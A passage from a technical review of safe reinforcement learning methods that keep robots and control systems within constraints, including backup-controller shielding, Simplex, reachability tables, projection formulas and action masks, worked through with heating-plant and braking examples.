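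The constant k must be large enough that a safe action always exists. For a robot that can react continuously, k must be at least the time needed to stop from top speed. A vehicle with a top speed of 10 m/s and braking of 5 m/s² needs k = 2 seconds. At top speed, the index then requires 20 m of distance beyond the margins, although the vehicle can stop in 10 m. In one test task, this caution reduced rewards as k increased.

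When a proposal fails, ISSA searches as follows:

1. It chooses several random directions in the space of actions, starting from the proposal.
2. Along each direction it tries points at growing distances, doubling the step each time, until a point passes or lies outside the permitted range.
3. If a point passes, it repeatedly halves the gap between that point and the last unsafe one until it has located the edge closely enough.
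4. It sends the safe point closest to the proposal.
5. If no direction produced a safe point, it checks a grid of actions and refines the grid until one passes. It then searches the line between that action and the proposal for an edge.

In the heating example, suppose one direction lowers the boiler from its proposed 1.5 MW and leaves the CHP unit at 0.8 MW. With a first step of 0.15 MW, the search tries boiler settings of 1.35, 1.05 and 0.45 MW. The third gives a total of 1.25 MW and passes. Halving the interval eight times then places the boiler within 0.003 MW of the edge at 0.58 MW, after eleven checks in all.

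With a first step of 0.1 MW, the search tries 1.4, 1.2, 0.8 and 0 MW. The last two give totals of 1.6 and 0.8 MW, which lie on either side of the band, so the search finds no safe action in this direction. The grid is included to handle such cases.

Unlike random draws, the grid gives a firm limit on the number of checks. If the feasible set contains a small square (or hypercube, in higher dimensions), a grid with spacing narrower than its sides must have a point inside it. Without minimum outputs, the 15% band contains a square with sides of 0.18 MW, so 72 checks are enough (12 boiler settings times 6 CHP settings). The 1% band would need about 14,000.

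The proof relies on the feasible set being non-empty to show that this square exists, but a non-empty set may not contain a square. For example, the settings that exactly match demand form a line, which has infinitely many points but contains no square, and even an arbitrarily fine grid can miss all of them.

ISSA is a borderline case of a solver-free method. It runs only simulations and needs no derivatives or particular form of constraint, but it searches iteratively for an approximate projection, which the paper describes as black-box optimisation. A layer that stopped at the first safe point would avoid optimisation but make larger corrections.

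The safety theorems cover mobile robots that avoid circular obstacles on a flat surface. Speed, acceleration and turning rate must be bounded, and each permitted combination of acceleration and turning must have a control that produces it. The dynamics must be deterministic, the time step must be short enough, and at most one obstacle may be critical at a time. Under these conditions, a robot that starts in the safe set never leaves it. With an extra rule that stops it from circling an obstacle at constant distance, a robot that starts outside the safe set enters it in finite time.

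In eight simulated tasks where a robot with two controls had to reach goals or push boxes past hazards, ISSA had no violations during training, while two methods that limited the expected cost to zero still had some. On average, ISSA earned 95% of the reward of the three safe learning methods in the comparison, but on the hardest box-pushing task it earned only 73% of the unconstrained agent's reward. ISSA checked its actions in the same physics simulator that ran the tasks, so its predictions had no model error. The experiments therefore do not show how it would perform with an imperfect simulator.

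Search times rose with the complexity of the robot. These are averages over 200 searches without parallel computing:

| Robot | Directions | Found a safe action without the grid | Time per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two controls | 3 | 96.2% | 0.023 s |
| Two controls | 10 | 100% | 0.076 s |
| Four legs, 12 controls | 3 | 80.2% | 0.068 s |
| Four legs, 12 controls | 20 | 98.1% | 0.461 s |

In the settings the researchers chose, the search needed only twice as many directions for 12 controls as for two, so it does not always show the exponential growth calculated earlier. But 0.461 seconds is too slow for a walking robot that acts 50 times a second. The remaining 1.9% of searches use a grid, which for 12 controls has a trillion points even with only ten values per control.

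The researchers also tested an artificial problem in which half the range of each control was safe, so that p = 1/2ⁿ for n controls. They ran exponentially more search directions in parallel as n grew, which kept the search time nearly constant. The total work still grew exponentially, so a real robot would need correspondingly more processors.

### Stopping after a fixed number of draws

A cap on the number of draws gives rejection sampling a fixed worst case. The layer draws at most N actions and sends a fallback action if none passes. SafeFallback corresponds to N = 1 and GiveSafe to no cap.

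Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, criticise ARAM because rejection sampling has no guaranteed computing time. They stop rejection sampling after 100 failed draws and, if the feasible set is convex, switch to a random walk inside it. Each step takes a line through the current point in a random direction, calculates where the line leaves the set at each end, and draws the next point between those ends. For well-proportioned sets, the walk's computing time grows with the cube of the number of action settings. The layer must already have a safe action from which to start the walk.

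On 6,000 random problems with two to six settings, rejection sampling was usually faster than the random walk but occasionally took very long. Combining the two methods removed these extreme cases. The random walk cannot be used on general non-convex sets, such as the heating plant's. Stolz and colleagues recommend capping the sampling and then using a known safe action, but warn that this biases the choice of actions.

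The last column of the first table shows the size of this bias for N = 100. The fallback almost never runs with the 15% band, but it runs in 30% of steps with the 1% band and in 91% with the ten conditions. With the ten conditions, the layer usually makes 100 checks before sending the action that SafeFallback would send after one.

The search time also depends on how long each check takes. If a list of linear inequalities describes the feasible set, a check evaluates each inequality. If the set is a zonotope, a symmetrical shape built by adding line segments, Stolz and colleagues note that checking one action requires solving a linear program. Rejection sampling would then call a solver at every draw.

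A fixed list of candidates can replace the random draws. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) uses one for a robot that moves batteries. Its list starts with scaled versions of the robot's command, continues with blends of the command and an escape movement, and ends with the escape movement itself. The robot takes the first candidate that passes the safety check. The length of the list limits the number of checks, and its order means the robot tries small corrections first.

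A cap on the number of draws preserves a hard guarantee only if the fallback action is safe. *CS-Pi* (2026) samples repeatedly from a robot policy that generates actions by gradually removing noise. The method projects each unsafe draw onto the safe set, adds some noise and runs the policy again. If it reaches the cap without a safe draw, it must return either the last draw, which may be unsafe, or a projection, which is safe but may be an action the policy would rarely generate. On a real robot, the method completed 55% of trials safely and successfully, compared with 40% for projection alone.

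Drawing more samples may add little once good fallbacks exist. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026), a safety filter chose among a robot policy's candidates and up to two fallbacks. The researchers tested each part of the filter separately on only one policy, where most of the benefit came from comparing the original proposal with the fallbacks. On one group of tasks, the full filter raised the share of episodes that were both safe and successful by 19.5 percentage points, although overall success fell from 88% to 83%.

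*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) uses an emergency stop as its first fallback and requires the designer to verify it in advance for every state the robot may operate in. It also recommends reporting both the collision rate and how often each fallback runs, because a robot that avoids collisions only by stopping constantly is of little use.

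## What replaces the solver when danger lies several steps ahead?

An emergency stop prevents a collision only if the robot starts braking early enough. The predictive safety filter checks whether there is still time by searching for a sequence of safe actions at every step, which requires a run-time solver. A safety layer can avoid this search by testing only the sequence that a known backup controller would produce, or by looking up the answer in a safe set that the designer computed beforehand.

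### Simulating the backup

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, tests the backup controller by simulation and calls the method model predictive shielding (MPS). The designer supplies an exact simulator, a backup controller and a control-invariant set in which this controller keeps the system safe forever. At every step:

1. The agent proposes an action a in state s.
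2. The layer simulates a for one step and obtains the next state s′.
3. From s′, it simulates the backup controller and examines up to N states, including s′.
4. If the simulated run enters the control-invariant set before it breaks a constraint, the layer sends a to the system.
5. If the run breaks a constraint first, or does not reach the set in time, the layer sends the backup controller's action for s.

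Like SafeFallback, MPS sends either the agent's action or a fallback action, but it also checks what happens after the action and whether the fallback will still work then.

A state is recoverable if the backup controller, started there, would reach the control-invariant set safely within the N states. Bastani proves that the system never leaves the recoverable states, using the same kind of induction that Krasowski and colleagues use for verified safe actions. The system starts in the control-invariant set, so the first state is recoverable. The check passes an action only if it leads to another recoverable state. If an action fails, the layer sends the backup controller's action instead. The next state is then the second state of a run already known to succeed, so it is recoverable too.

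This guarantee, again, does not depend on the policy. It also lets the layer abandon a simulation that takes too long and count the proposal as failed, because the backup controller's action is safe anyway.

In the braking example, the backup controller is full braking, and the control-invariant set contains every state in which the vehicle stands still in front of the wall. The simulation accepts and rejects the same actions as the rule d ≥ v²/10, but the designer doesn't have to derive the rule. The computation per step grows in proportion to N. Full braking reduces speed by 0.5 m/s in each 0.1-second step, so stopping from 10 m/s takes 20 steps and N must be at least 21. With N = 11, the layer could confirm only stops from 5 m/s or less, so the vehicle would remain safe but could never go faster than that.

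### Simplex and its stored region

Engineers switched between a trusted and an untrusted controller long before MPS. Crenshaw (2008) describes the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha presented in a 2001 paper, as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another. According to *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025), Simplex was originally meant to let engineers safely upgrade running control systems.

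In Simplex, the trusted controller is called the baseline controller and the untrusted one the advanced controller, which can be a reinforcement learning agent. The designer computes in advance a recoverable region that must contain no unsafe states and that the system must never leave under the baseline controller. At run time, the switching logic predicts every state the advanced controller's action could lead to within one control cycle. If all of them lie in the region, it allows the action. Otherwise, it hands control to the baseline controller. The induction is the same as for MPS, except that a stored region replaces the long simulation.

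The stored region is usually too small. Maderbacher and colleagues model systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, and no algorithm can always determine exactly which states such systems can reach. Verification tools therefore overestimate the set of reachable states, and the errors accumulate along the run. If the overestimate includes an unsafe state, the tool cannot confirm that the baseline controller is safe, even when it is.

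Maderbacher and colleagues therefore enlarge the region during operation. In their small example, a quantity x rises or falls and must stay between −3 and 8. The baseline controller makes x fall when it is between 0 and 5, makes it rise when it is between −5 and 0, and otherwise leaves the direction unchanged. Starting from values between 0 and 1, the analysis gives a recoverable region from −1 to 2, which is only 27% of the permitted range. The advanced controller wants x to be as high as possible:

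- At x = 2 it proposes to rise to 4. The analysis shows that the baseline controller would bring x back down from there, so the region grows to 4.
- It then proposes to rise to 6. There the baseline controller would leave x rising until it passed 8. A repair procedure finds that two "down" commands bring x back into the region and adds them to the baseline controller, so the region grows to 6.
- A second repair extends it to 8.

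The region now covers 82% of the permitted range. Each extension requires a new reachability analysis, which takes much more computation than a lookup. Maderbacher and colleagues acknowledge that most systems lack the computing power to do this analysis while running. They suggest collecting the rejected states and analysing them later, with the baseline controller in charge until the result is available.

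### How good does the backup have to be?

The backup controller determines how much freedom the agent has. If the vehicle's backup braked at 2.5 m/s² instead of 5 m/s², stopping from 10 m/s would take 20 m instead of 10 m, and the layer would take over about 10 m earlier. The type of manoeuvre also matters. A vehicle that could steer around the wall would still have to brake, because the layer tests only braking.

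Bastani builds the backup from two parts. A recovery policy brings the system near a state of rest, such as standing upright for a walking robot, and an equilibrium controller holds it there. The recovery policy can be any policy, including a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, because the layer simulates it before relying on it. If a learned recovery policy makes an error, it fails in the simulation and the layer rejects the agent's proposal, so the error cannot let an unsafe action through, as an error in a learned critic can.

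Only the equilibrium controller needs a proof. Bastani's proof uses a quadratic function of the state, V(x) = xᵀPx, which measures how far the system is from rest. An offline optimisation looks for the largest ε such that every state with V(x) ≤ ε is safe and V never rises from one step to the next within that region, so the system can never leave it. The optimisation is a sum-of-squares program, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. At run time, the layer only evaluates V and compares it with ε.

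Bastani tested MPS on a simulated cart that had to move to the right while balancing a pole within 0.15 radians (about 9°) of upright. MPS examined up to 100 states per check. In 200-step runs, the length used in training, the learned policy was always safe without MPS. In 1,000-step runs, it was almost never safe alone, but it remained safe throughout with MPS. When Bastani removed the recovery policy, the system was still safe, but the cart hardly moved because it could not leave the small region around rest.

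The theorem doesn't strictly cover this experiment. It requires the equations of motion to be polynomials, and those of the cart and pole are not, so Bastani approximated them with polynomials to compute the region. The approximation is very accurate near the upright position, but Bastani states that the formal guarantee no longer holds when the equations are approximated.

A backup that focuses on safety can also prevent the agent from finishing its task. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises MPS for this and adds a local planner that chooses recovery actions that also make progress on the task. The planner reintroduces search at run time, but safety still depends on the backup.

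### What if the simulator is uncertain?

MPS requires an exact model of how the system will respond. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends it to random disturbances. This version constructs a backup controller for the current state while the system runs, but Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) object in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* that it relies on heuristics that break the safety guarantee.

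Their own method learns the simulator during training with Gaussian processes, statistical models that give a prediction together with its uncertainty. The layer predicts the result of the agent's proposed action and then of the backup controller's actions. Each step's prediction is an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability. The proposed action passes if all the ellipsoids lie within the constraints and the last one lies inside the control-invariant set.

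Goodall and Belardinelli avoid random simulations because they are too slow for strict limits. By a formula they quote, each check needs about 46,000 samples to rule out a failure probability above 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence.

The guarantee is probabilistic. Each check allows a small probability of failure, and these probabilities add up over the run. In a task where a one-legged robot had to hop for 1,000 steps, the tolerance was 1 in 10,000 per step, so the guaranteed probability of a safe run was 90%. The guarantee holds only if the learned model is well calibrated, meaning its true errors stay within the range it predicts. Early in training it was not yet well calibrated, and violations occurred.

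The method also needs more prior knowledge than the phrase "unknown dynamics" suggests, because the designer has to supply a linear backup controller and a set that remains control-invariant under every permitted disturbance. For the hopping robot, Goodall and Belardinelli derived the controller from the simulator's own dynamics.

One of the checks uses a numerical solver to test whether an ellipsoid lies on the permitted side of a limit a·x ≤ b. The solver finds the point of the ellipsoid with the largest a·x. If the ellipsoid has centre μ, covariance matrix Σ and radius z, this largest value is a·μ + z√(aᵀΣa), so a designer could replace the solver with this formula.

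At the end of training, the method had no violations in any of ten tasks, but its backup can be conservative. In the hopping robot task, the layer overruled the agent at every step, and the robot earned only the 1,000-point bonus for staying upright and nothing for moving forward. In a version of the cart task that rewarded movement, the agent earned 30.7 points, compared with 43.2 for MPS, which had the exact simulator. PPO-Lagrangian, which uses soft constraints, earned 171 but was safe only 81% of the time.

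### Shields: solving a game in advance

If a system has a finite number of states, the designer can work out every safe action before training, and the result is called a shield. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain the calculation as a game in which the agent chooses an action and the environment then chooses the worst possible response. The designer writes the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time such as "never" or "within 30 minutes". A standard procedure turns the requirement into an automaton that tracks what has already happened, then combines the automaton with the model of the system.

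Suppose the CHP unit in the heating plant has to run for at least an hour, or four steps, once it has started. Heat demand is 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 MW and can move by at most one level per step. The state consists of the demand and the number of steps for which the unit must still run, from 0 to 3, which makes 20 states. The calculation works backwards from the violations:

1. At a demand of 0.4 MW, the top of the 15% band is 0.46 MW, and the CHP unit cannot go below 0.5 MW. The three states with this demand and at least one compulsory step left are unsafe.
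2. At 0.6 MW with two or three compulsory steps left, demand can fall to 0.4 MW while the unit still has to run. These two states are dangerous.
3. At 0.8 MW with three compulsory steps left, demand can fall to 0.6 MW with two steps left, which is dangerous. So this state is dangerous too.
4. Another round adds no further states, and the calculation ends.

The plant can stay within the other 14 states forever. Once started, the unit must run for three more steps, so the shield permits a start only at a demand of 1.2 MW. At 1.0 MW, demand could fall to 0.4 MW in three steps, while the unit still had one step to run. Checking only the current step would have allowed a start at any demand of 0.6 MW or more.

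At run time, the layer looks up the permitted actions for the current state in a table. It can give the agent this list before it chooses, which is called action masking, or replace a forbidden action afterwards. Neither method needs a projection. If the designer wants the replacement to resemble the agent's choice, the layer can compare that choice with each permitted action.

A shield of this kind blocks only actions that could make a violation unavoidable, so it is as permissive as the model allows. It can still be very cautious because it ignores how likely events are. For example, it forbids a start at 1.0 MW even if demand almost never falls by 0.6 MW in 45 minutes.

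Könighofer and colleagues also describe probabilistic shields, which permit an action if the risk of a violation over a given number of steps can still be kept within a limit. The shield applies this limit afresh at every step. In one of their examples, the limit is 10% over four steps, and the agent can choose between an action with a 10% risk of failure and one with no risk. The shield permits the risky action each time because the agent could choose the safe one from then on. An agent that takes the risky action four times fails with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, so the shield does not enforce even the chance constraint it was computed for.

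The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the game. Könighofer and colleagues report shields for environments with billions of states, which is possible partly because designers leave out features that don't affect safety, such as a drone's destination.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability and the cost of a grid

Robots have continuous positions and speeds, so a designer who wants a similar table has to divide each of them into small intervals. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the value V(s), the worst constraint value that the best policy cannot avoid, at every point of such a grid. In discrete time, the calculation starts with V(s) = h(s), the constraint value in the state itself, and then repeatedly sets

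V(s) = max{ h(s), min over a of V(next state) }

until the values stop changing. If disturbances are possible, each update uses the worst one. The designer stores V, and often the best action as well. At run time the layer lets the agent act while V is safely below zero and sends the stored action when V gets close to zero, so no projection is necessary.

The method finds the largest possible safe set, apart from grid errors, and so it is the least conservative of all. But the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. With 100 points per dimension, the costs are:

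| State dimensions | Cells | Memory at 4 bytes per cell | Time at 10 ms per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 million | 4 megabytes | 2.8 hours |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 4 terabytes | 317 years |
| 10 | 100 billion billion | 400 million terabytes | 32 billion years |

The last column assumes one calculation per cell on a single processor. More processors would shorten the time but not reduce the memory. Gros and Zanon (2021) write in *MPC & RL* that computing the set of safe actions is "as hard as" dynamic programming, the step-by-step method for finding an optimal policy. Where dynamic programming on a grid is feasible, the designer could often compute a good policy directly and would have less need for reinforcement learning.

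A coarser grid saves memory but makes the layer more cautious. To keep the guarantee, the layer can treat a cell as safe only if every state in it is safe. With speed intervals 0.2 m/s wide, a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s may share a cell with one at 10.2 m/s, so the layer must require 10.4 m of braking distance instead of 10 m. With intervals 2 m/s wide, it must require 14.4 m.

A stored set is also hard to use in new surroundings, because it applies only to the obstacles for which the designer computed it. To cover an obstacle at any position on a flat floor, the state needs two more dimensions, which multiplies the number of grid points by 10,000. MPS only has to include the obstacle in its next simulation, provided the sensors detect it. Bastani gives this as a main reason for checking safety during operation. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear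 dynamical systems* (2018) also avoids the exponential offline calculation, but it has to solve an optimisation problem online.

### Feasible sets from offline model predictive control

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026) run a predictive controller's planning calculation before training to find which combinations of state and action still leave a way to satisfy the constraints. The designer stores these combinations as a feasible state-action space, which excludes any action that takes the system past what they call a "point of no return", even if the violation would come much later.

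At run time, a filter projects the agent's action onto the stored set. Whether this needs a solver depends on the shape of the set. If the action has one setting and its safe values form an interval, the filter only needs to compare the action with the interval's limits, as it did for the boiler running alone. If the action has several settings and the set is irregular, the filter has to search the stored points or solve a projection problem.

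Schäfer and colleagues tested the method on a nonlinear laboratory device with one degree of freedom. The agent explored safely and learned a stable policy on the real hardware. If the device's state consists of a position and a speed and it has one input, the space has three dimensions, as in the first row of the table above. A robot arm with six joints would have 12 state dimensions and six inputs, so the test does not show that the approach works for larger systems.

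A designer can also restrict what the agent chooses from. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) gives the agent a finite library of feedback controllers for a drone, and each action selects one. The designer certifies beforehand that every controller keeps the tracking error, the drone's deviation from its intended path, within the same set. Because the controllers share this set, any sequence of choices is safe, including a random one, and the layer has nothing to check or project. If each controller were safe only in its own set, switching could leave the drone in a state from which the new controller fails. The drone can do only what the controllers in the library allow.

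### Learning a backup for ten dimensions

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) avoid the grid by combining a simulated backup with action projection. Their method, PS2-RL, first trains a backup policy solely to reach a small, certified control-invariant set safely and quickly. Its reward is βᴺ if it arrives in N steps without a violation, and zero otherwise. If β were 0.99, arriving after 20 steps would earn 0.82 and after 100 steps 0.37. A faster backup can safely reach the set from more states within the same simulated time.

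At run time, the layer simulates the backup from the current state and calculates how a small change in the present action would shift each point of the simulated run. This gives linear inequalities for the action, and a quadratic program finds the closest action that satisfies them all. The backup's own action always satisfies them, so the program always has a solution. But the number of inequalities grows with the length of the simulation, which Yun and colleagues note rules out a closed-form answer, so PS2-RL still needs a run-time solver.

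Yun and colleagues compared a hand-designed backup with a learned one on a simulated quadrotor with a ten-dimensional state. The drone had to follow a vertical loop whose top was 3.5 m high while staying below a 3 m ceiling. The hand-designed backup recovered from 60% of the relevant states and the learned one from 84%. Near the ceiling, the shares were 35.5% and 69.3%. The average position error was 1.34 m with the hand-designed backup and 0.59 m with the learned one. MPS had an error of 1.99 m, although it was allowed to simulate further ahead. None of the three had any violations in 10,000 test episodes.

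Training took 40 minutes for the backup and almost 13 hours for the main policy. Each decision then took 0.62 milliseconds on a graphics processor, for a quadratic program with four unknowns and 110 inequalities. Adding two walls raised the number of inequalities to 312 and the time per decision to 0.82 milliseconds. A grid with 100 points in each of the ten dimensions would be too large to store.

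Yun and colleagues measured how much freedom a learned backup gives up by comparing it with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability on a vehicle with only three state dimensions. In the main test, which used a grid of 201 × 121 × 201 (about 4.9 million) points, the learned backup recovered from over 40% more states than the hand-designed one. In a separate test with a longer simulation, the learned backup's safe set covered 98.18% of the largest possible safe set at 5 m/s. Nobody can make the same comparison for the quadrotor, because finding its largest safe set would take too much computation.

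In this experiment, the vehicle also left its lane under MPS in 2.2% of episodes, by up to 0.67 m, which the theory should rule out. The proof is sound, so the test must have violated one of its assumptions, perhaps because the vehicle kept moving between the layer's checks of its state. PS2-RL had no violations there, but its guarantee has similar conditions, since the model must be exact and control-affine and the layer must check the simulated run at short enough intervals.

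### Has the optimisation gone, or only moved?

The methods differ in what the designer prepares and what the layer still has to do at each step:

| Method | Prepared in advance | Done at each step | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPS | Backup and small control-invariant set | Simulate up to N states | No |
| Simplex | Backup and recoverable region | Predict one control cycle and look up the region | No |
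| Gaussian-process shielding | Linear backup and control-invariant set | Predict up to N ellipsoids | No |
| Shield for a finite system | Table of permitted actions | Look up the state | No |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Grid of values and actions | Look up the state | No |
| Offline predictive control | Set of safe state-action pairs | Find the closest safe action | Yes, sometimes by formula |
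| Certified controller library | Controllers that share a safe set | Run the chosen controller | No |
| PS2-RL | Learned backup and small control-invariant set | Simulate the backup and solve a quadratic program | Yes, with a solver |

For a vehicle that can brake to a standstill, the optimisation disappears entirely, because full braking is an obvious backup and a parked vehicle is an obvious safe state. The designer needs only a simulator. For a balancing robot, most of the optimisation moves offline, into the sum-of-squares program and the training of the recovery policy. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability and offline predictive control move all the planning offline, but they also enlarge it enormously, because an offline calculation has to cover every state the system might visit, while an online solver handles only the states it does visit.

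For systems with more than about six state dimensions, this leaves a simulated backup as the main solver-free option. It takes little compute and can give a hard guarantee, but the agent can go only where that one backup could still keep it safe. Learning the backup enlarges this region without weakening the proof. PS2-RL shows how much larger the region can become, and its learned backup could in principle also be used in MPS, which would remove the last solver. The layer would then replace a rejected action with the backup's action instead of making the smallest safe correction. Yun and colleagues' results don't show how much this would reduce performance, since PS2-RL's lead over MPS could come from the better backup, the smaller corrections or both.

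## Can a formula turn any proposed action into a safe one?

Yun and colleagues need a solver for their projection because more than a hundred linear inequalities limit the same four unknowns. With a single inequality, a short formula gives the closest safe action. Write the constraint as g·x ≤ b, where x is the action, b is a number and the vector g contains one coefficient for each setting. If a proposal a breaks this constraint, the closest safe action follows in three steps:

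1. It lies on the boundary, where g·x = b. If it lay further inside, a slightly smaller correction would also be safe.
2. The shortest path from a to the boundary meets it at a right angle, which is the direction of g. So x = a − λg for some number λ.
3. Inserting this into g·x = b gives λ = (g·a − b)/(g·g).

A proposal that passes needs no correction, so the complete formula is

x = a − max{0, (g·a − b)/(g·g)} g.

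In the heating example, the upper edge of the band limits boiler heat plus CHP heat to 1.38 MW, so g = (1, 1) and b = 1.38. For a proposed 1.5 MW from the boiler and 0.8 MW from the CHP unit, λ = 0.92/2 = 0.46, and the formula gives 1.04 and 0.34 MW. As before, raising the CHP unit to its minimum then puts the total 0.16 MW above the band.

Repeating both corrections leaves an excess of 0.08 MW, and each further round halves it. The settings approach the closest safe action, 0.88 and 0.5 MW, but never reach it. Many solvers also work by repeating a correction until the error is small enough.

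If the designer knew that the band's upper edge and the CHP minimum both bind (hold with equality), two equations would give 0.88 and 0.5 MW directly. The hard part of the projection is finding which constraints bind.

### A learned constraint and one wall at a time

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, avoided this difficulty by assuming that at most one constraint binds at a time. Their safety layer monitors measured quantities, such as a temperature or the distance to a wall, and predicts each one a step ahead:

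next value ≈ current value + g(s)·a.

A small neural network computes g(s) from the state. The predicted next value is linear in the action, so a limit on it has the form g·x ≤ b. The layer calculates λ for every constraint and applies only the correction with the largest λ. In the heating example, λ is 0.46 for the total and zero for the CHP minimum, which the original proposal already satisfies. The layer would therefore send the impossible action of 1.04 and 0.34 MW.

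The assumption suits an object that avoids walls, since usually only one wall is close. Dalal and colleagues saw no problems near corners, and they suggest combining the constraints for two walls into one constraint on the distance to the nearer wall.

Dalal and colleagues trained the networks on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. In four simulated tasks, a ball or a spaceship then had to reach a target without touching the boundary. Agents with the layer never violated a constraint in any of the ten runs per task, whereas agents trained with penalties did so many times. The published counts come from test episodes, one after each training episode, but the researchers state that the agent never broke a constraint in training either.

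This is strong experimental evidence but not a hard guarantee, because nothing limits the networks' prediction errors. Krasowski and colleagues therefore list the method among those with probabilistic guarantees. Low prediction error was also not a reliable sign of safety. When Dalal and colleagues collected data with one random action per episode instead of a new one at every step, the predictions became more accurate but the layer performed worse.

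The random episodes also ended whenever the object crossed the boundary, so violations could occur before the layer existed. On a real system, Dalal and colleagues expect a cautious backup controller to take over at a stricter limit.

A one-step prediction also doesn't account for momentum, so the layer relies on a margin. It started correcting when the ball came within 0.1 of a wall, or the spaceship within 0.05, in spaces 1 wide. The vehicle in the braking example would need a margin of 10 m.

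In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) look further ahead by training several critics to predict whether a four-legged robot will avoid failure for the next half second, or 25 steps. The layer approximates this prediction as linear near the proposed action. It then corrects the action with almost the same formula, but divides by g·g + σ²/k instead of g·g. Here σ measures how much the critics disagree and k is a constant.

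If σ²/k equals g·g, the layer makes only half the correction. It therefore allows larger violations where the critics' estimates are less certain, which is the opposite of what a hard constraint requires. In simulations with pushes and noisy actions, the robot still succeeded more often with this method than with an unprotected policy or one with a learned barrier function.

### Masks for lists and boxes

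Projection leaves safe proposals unchanged and changes unsafe ones into safe ones. Action masking instead changes what the agent can choose from, so that every output of the policy leads to a safe action. If the set of safe actions is correct and not empty, the guarantee holds for any policy.

For a finite list of actions, the layer runs the safety check φ on every action, sets the probability of each unsafe one to zero and rescales the rest:

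safe policy(a) = φ(s, a) π(a|s) / Σ φ(s, a′) π(a′|s),

where the sum covers all actions a′. Suppose the boiler and the CHP unit can each be off or run at multiples of 0.1 MW within their ranges. There are then 20 × 7 = 140 combinations, of which 20 fall within the band at a demand of 1.2 MW. This mask works with the random forest and with a feasible set in separate pieces, because it needs only the check. But ten units with ten settings each would require ten billion checks per step.

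For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues propose stretching or shrinking the action range to fit a box of safe actions. For each setting separately, the new value is

safe minimum + (a − minimum) × (safe maximum − safe minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

They require the two boxes to share a centre, although the formula also gives safe actions when the centres differ. Every method they tested on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor kept the system safe, including both masks.

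With both heating units on, every boiler setting from 0.50 to 0.68 MW is safe with every CHP setting from 0.52 to 0.70 MW. The proposed 1.5 MW for the boiler and 0.8 MW for the CHP unit are 72% and 60% of the way through the units' full ranges, so the formula moves them to the same points in the safe ranges, 0.63 and 0.628 MW. The total of 1.258 MW is within the band. No larger box of settings fits inside the band, but this one covers only a fifth of the feasible settings with both units on. The band limits the sum, so more heat from one unit leaves less room for the other, and a box cannot represent this trade-off.

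### The gauge map

A polytope, a bounded set described by linear inequalities, can represent such trade-offs exactly. *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems* (Tabas and Zhang, 2021) gives a formula that maps a box onto any polytope with a known interior point p.

Let w be an action measured from p, so that each inequality becomes Fᵢ·w ≤ hᵢ with hᵢ greater than zero. The gauge function

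γ(w) = max over i of (Fᵢ·w / hᵢ)

is then 0 at p and 1 on the edge of the polytope. The policy network outputs a vector v whose entries lie between −1 and 1, and the layer sends

p + (largest absolute entry of v / γ(v)) × v.

The map keeps the direction of v. If v is halfway from the centre of its box to the edge, the resulting action is halfway from p to the edge of the polytope.

For the heating plant with both units on, let p be 0.6 MW from each. The total can then rise by 0.18 MW before it leaves the band. If the network outputs (0.5, 0.25), the band's upper edge is the tightest limit, and γ = 0.75/0.18 = 4.17. The layer multiplies the output by 0.5/4.17 = 0.12, adds the result to p, and sends 0.66 and 0.63 MW. Their total of 1.29 MW is halfway between p's total of 1.2 MW and the band's upper edge of 1.38 MW. Every safe pair of settings corresponds to exactly one network output, so the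 agent can still choose any point in the polytope.

The formula needs a new interior point whenever the safe action set changes, and finding one generally takes a linear program. Tabas and Zhang avoid this with a linear controller, which multiplies the state x by a fixed matrix K. They prove that its action Kx is an interior point of the safe action set whenever the state is strictly inside a control-invariant set. They compute K and the invariant set together before training by solving a semidefinite program (a convex problem whose unknowns form matrices), so the layer needs only the formula at run time.

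The map was tested on a simulated power grid with three generators, three controllable sources such as batteries, and three uncontrolled loads. The generators' angles had to stay within 0.1 radians of normal. The policy stayed within this limit throughout an example training run of 200 episodes and cost less to operate than the linear controller alone. A network trained with penalties broke the limit early in training and later stayed within it, but broke it again in a test with new disturbances.

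The guarantee covers a linear system with bounded disturbances. A real grid is nonlinear, so the disturbance bound must also include the error of the linear model. The simulation used the same linear model, so it did not test whether such a bound would hold.

### Ray, generator and distributional masks

Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, developed three masks for convex sets. The ray mask resembles the gauge map but starts from an ordinary proposal a. It draws a line from the centre c of the safe set through a, and sends

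c + (distance to the edge of the safe set / distance to the edge of the action range) × (a − c).

The mask measures both distances from c along this line. With c at 0.6 MW from each heating unit, the proposal of 1.5 and 0.8 MW is 64% of the way to the edge of the action range. The mask therefore moves the proposal to 0.695 and 0.621 MW, which is 64% of the way from c to the edge of the band.

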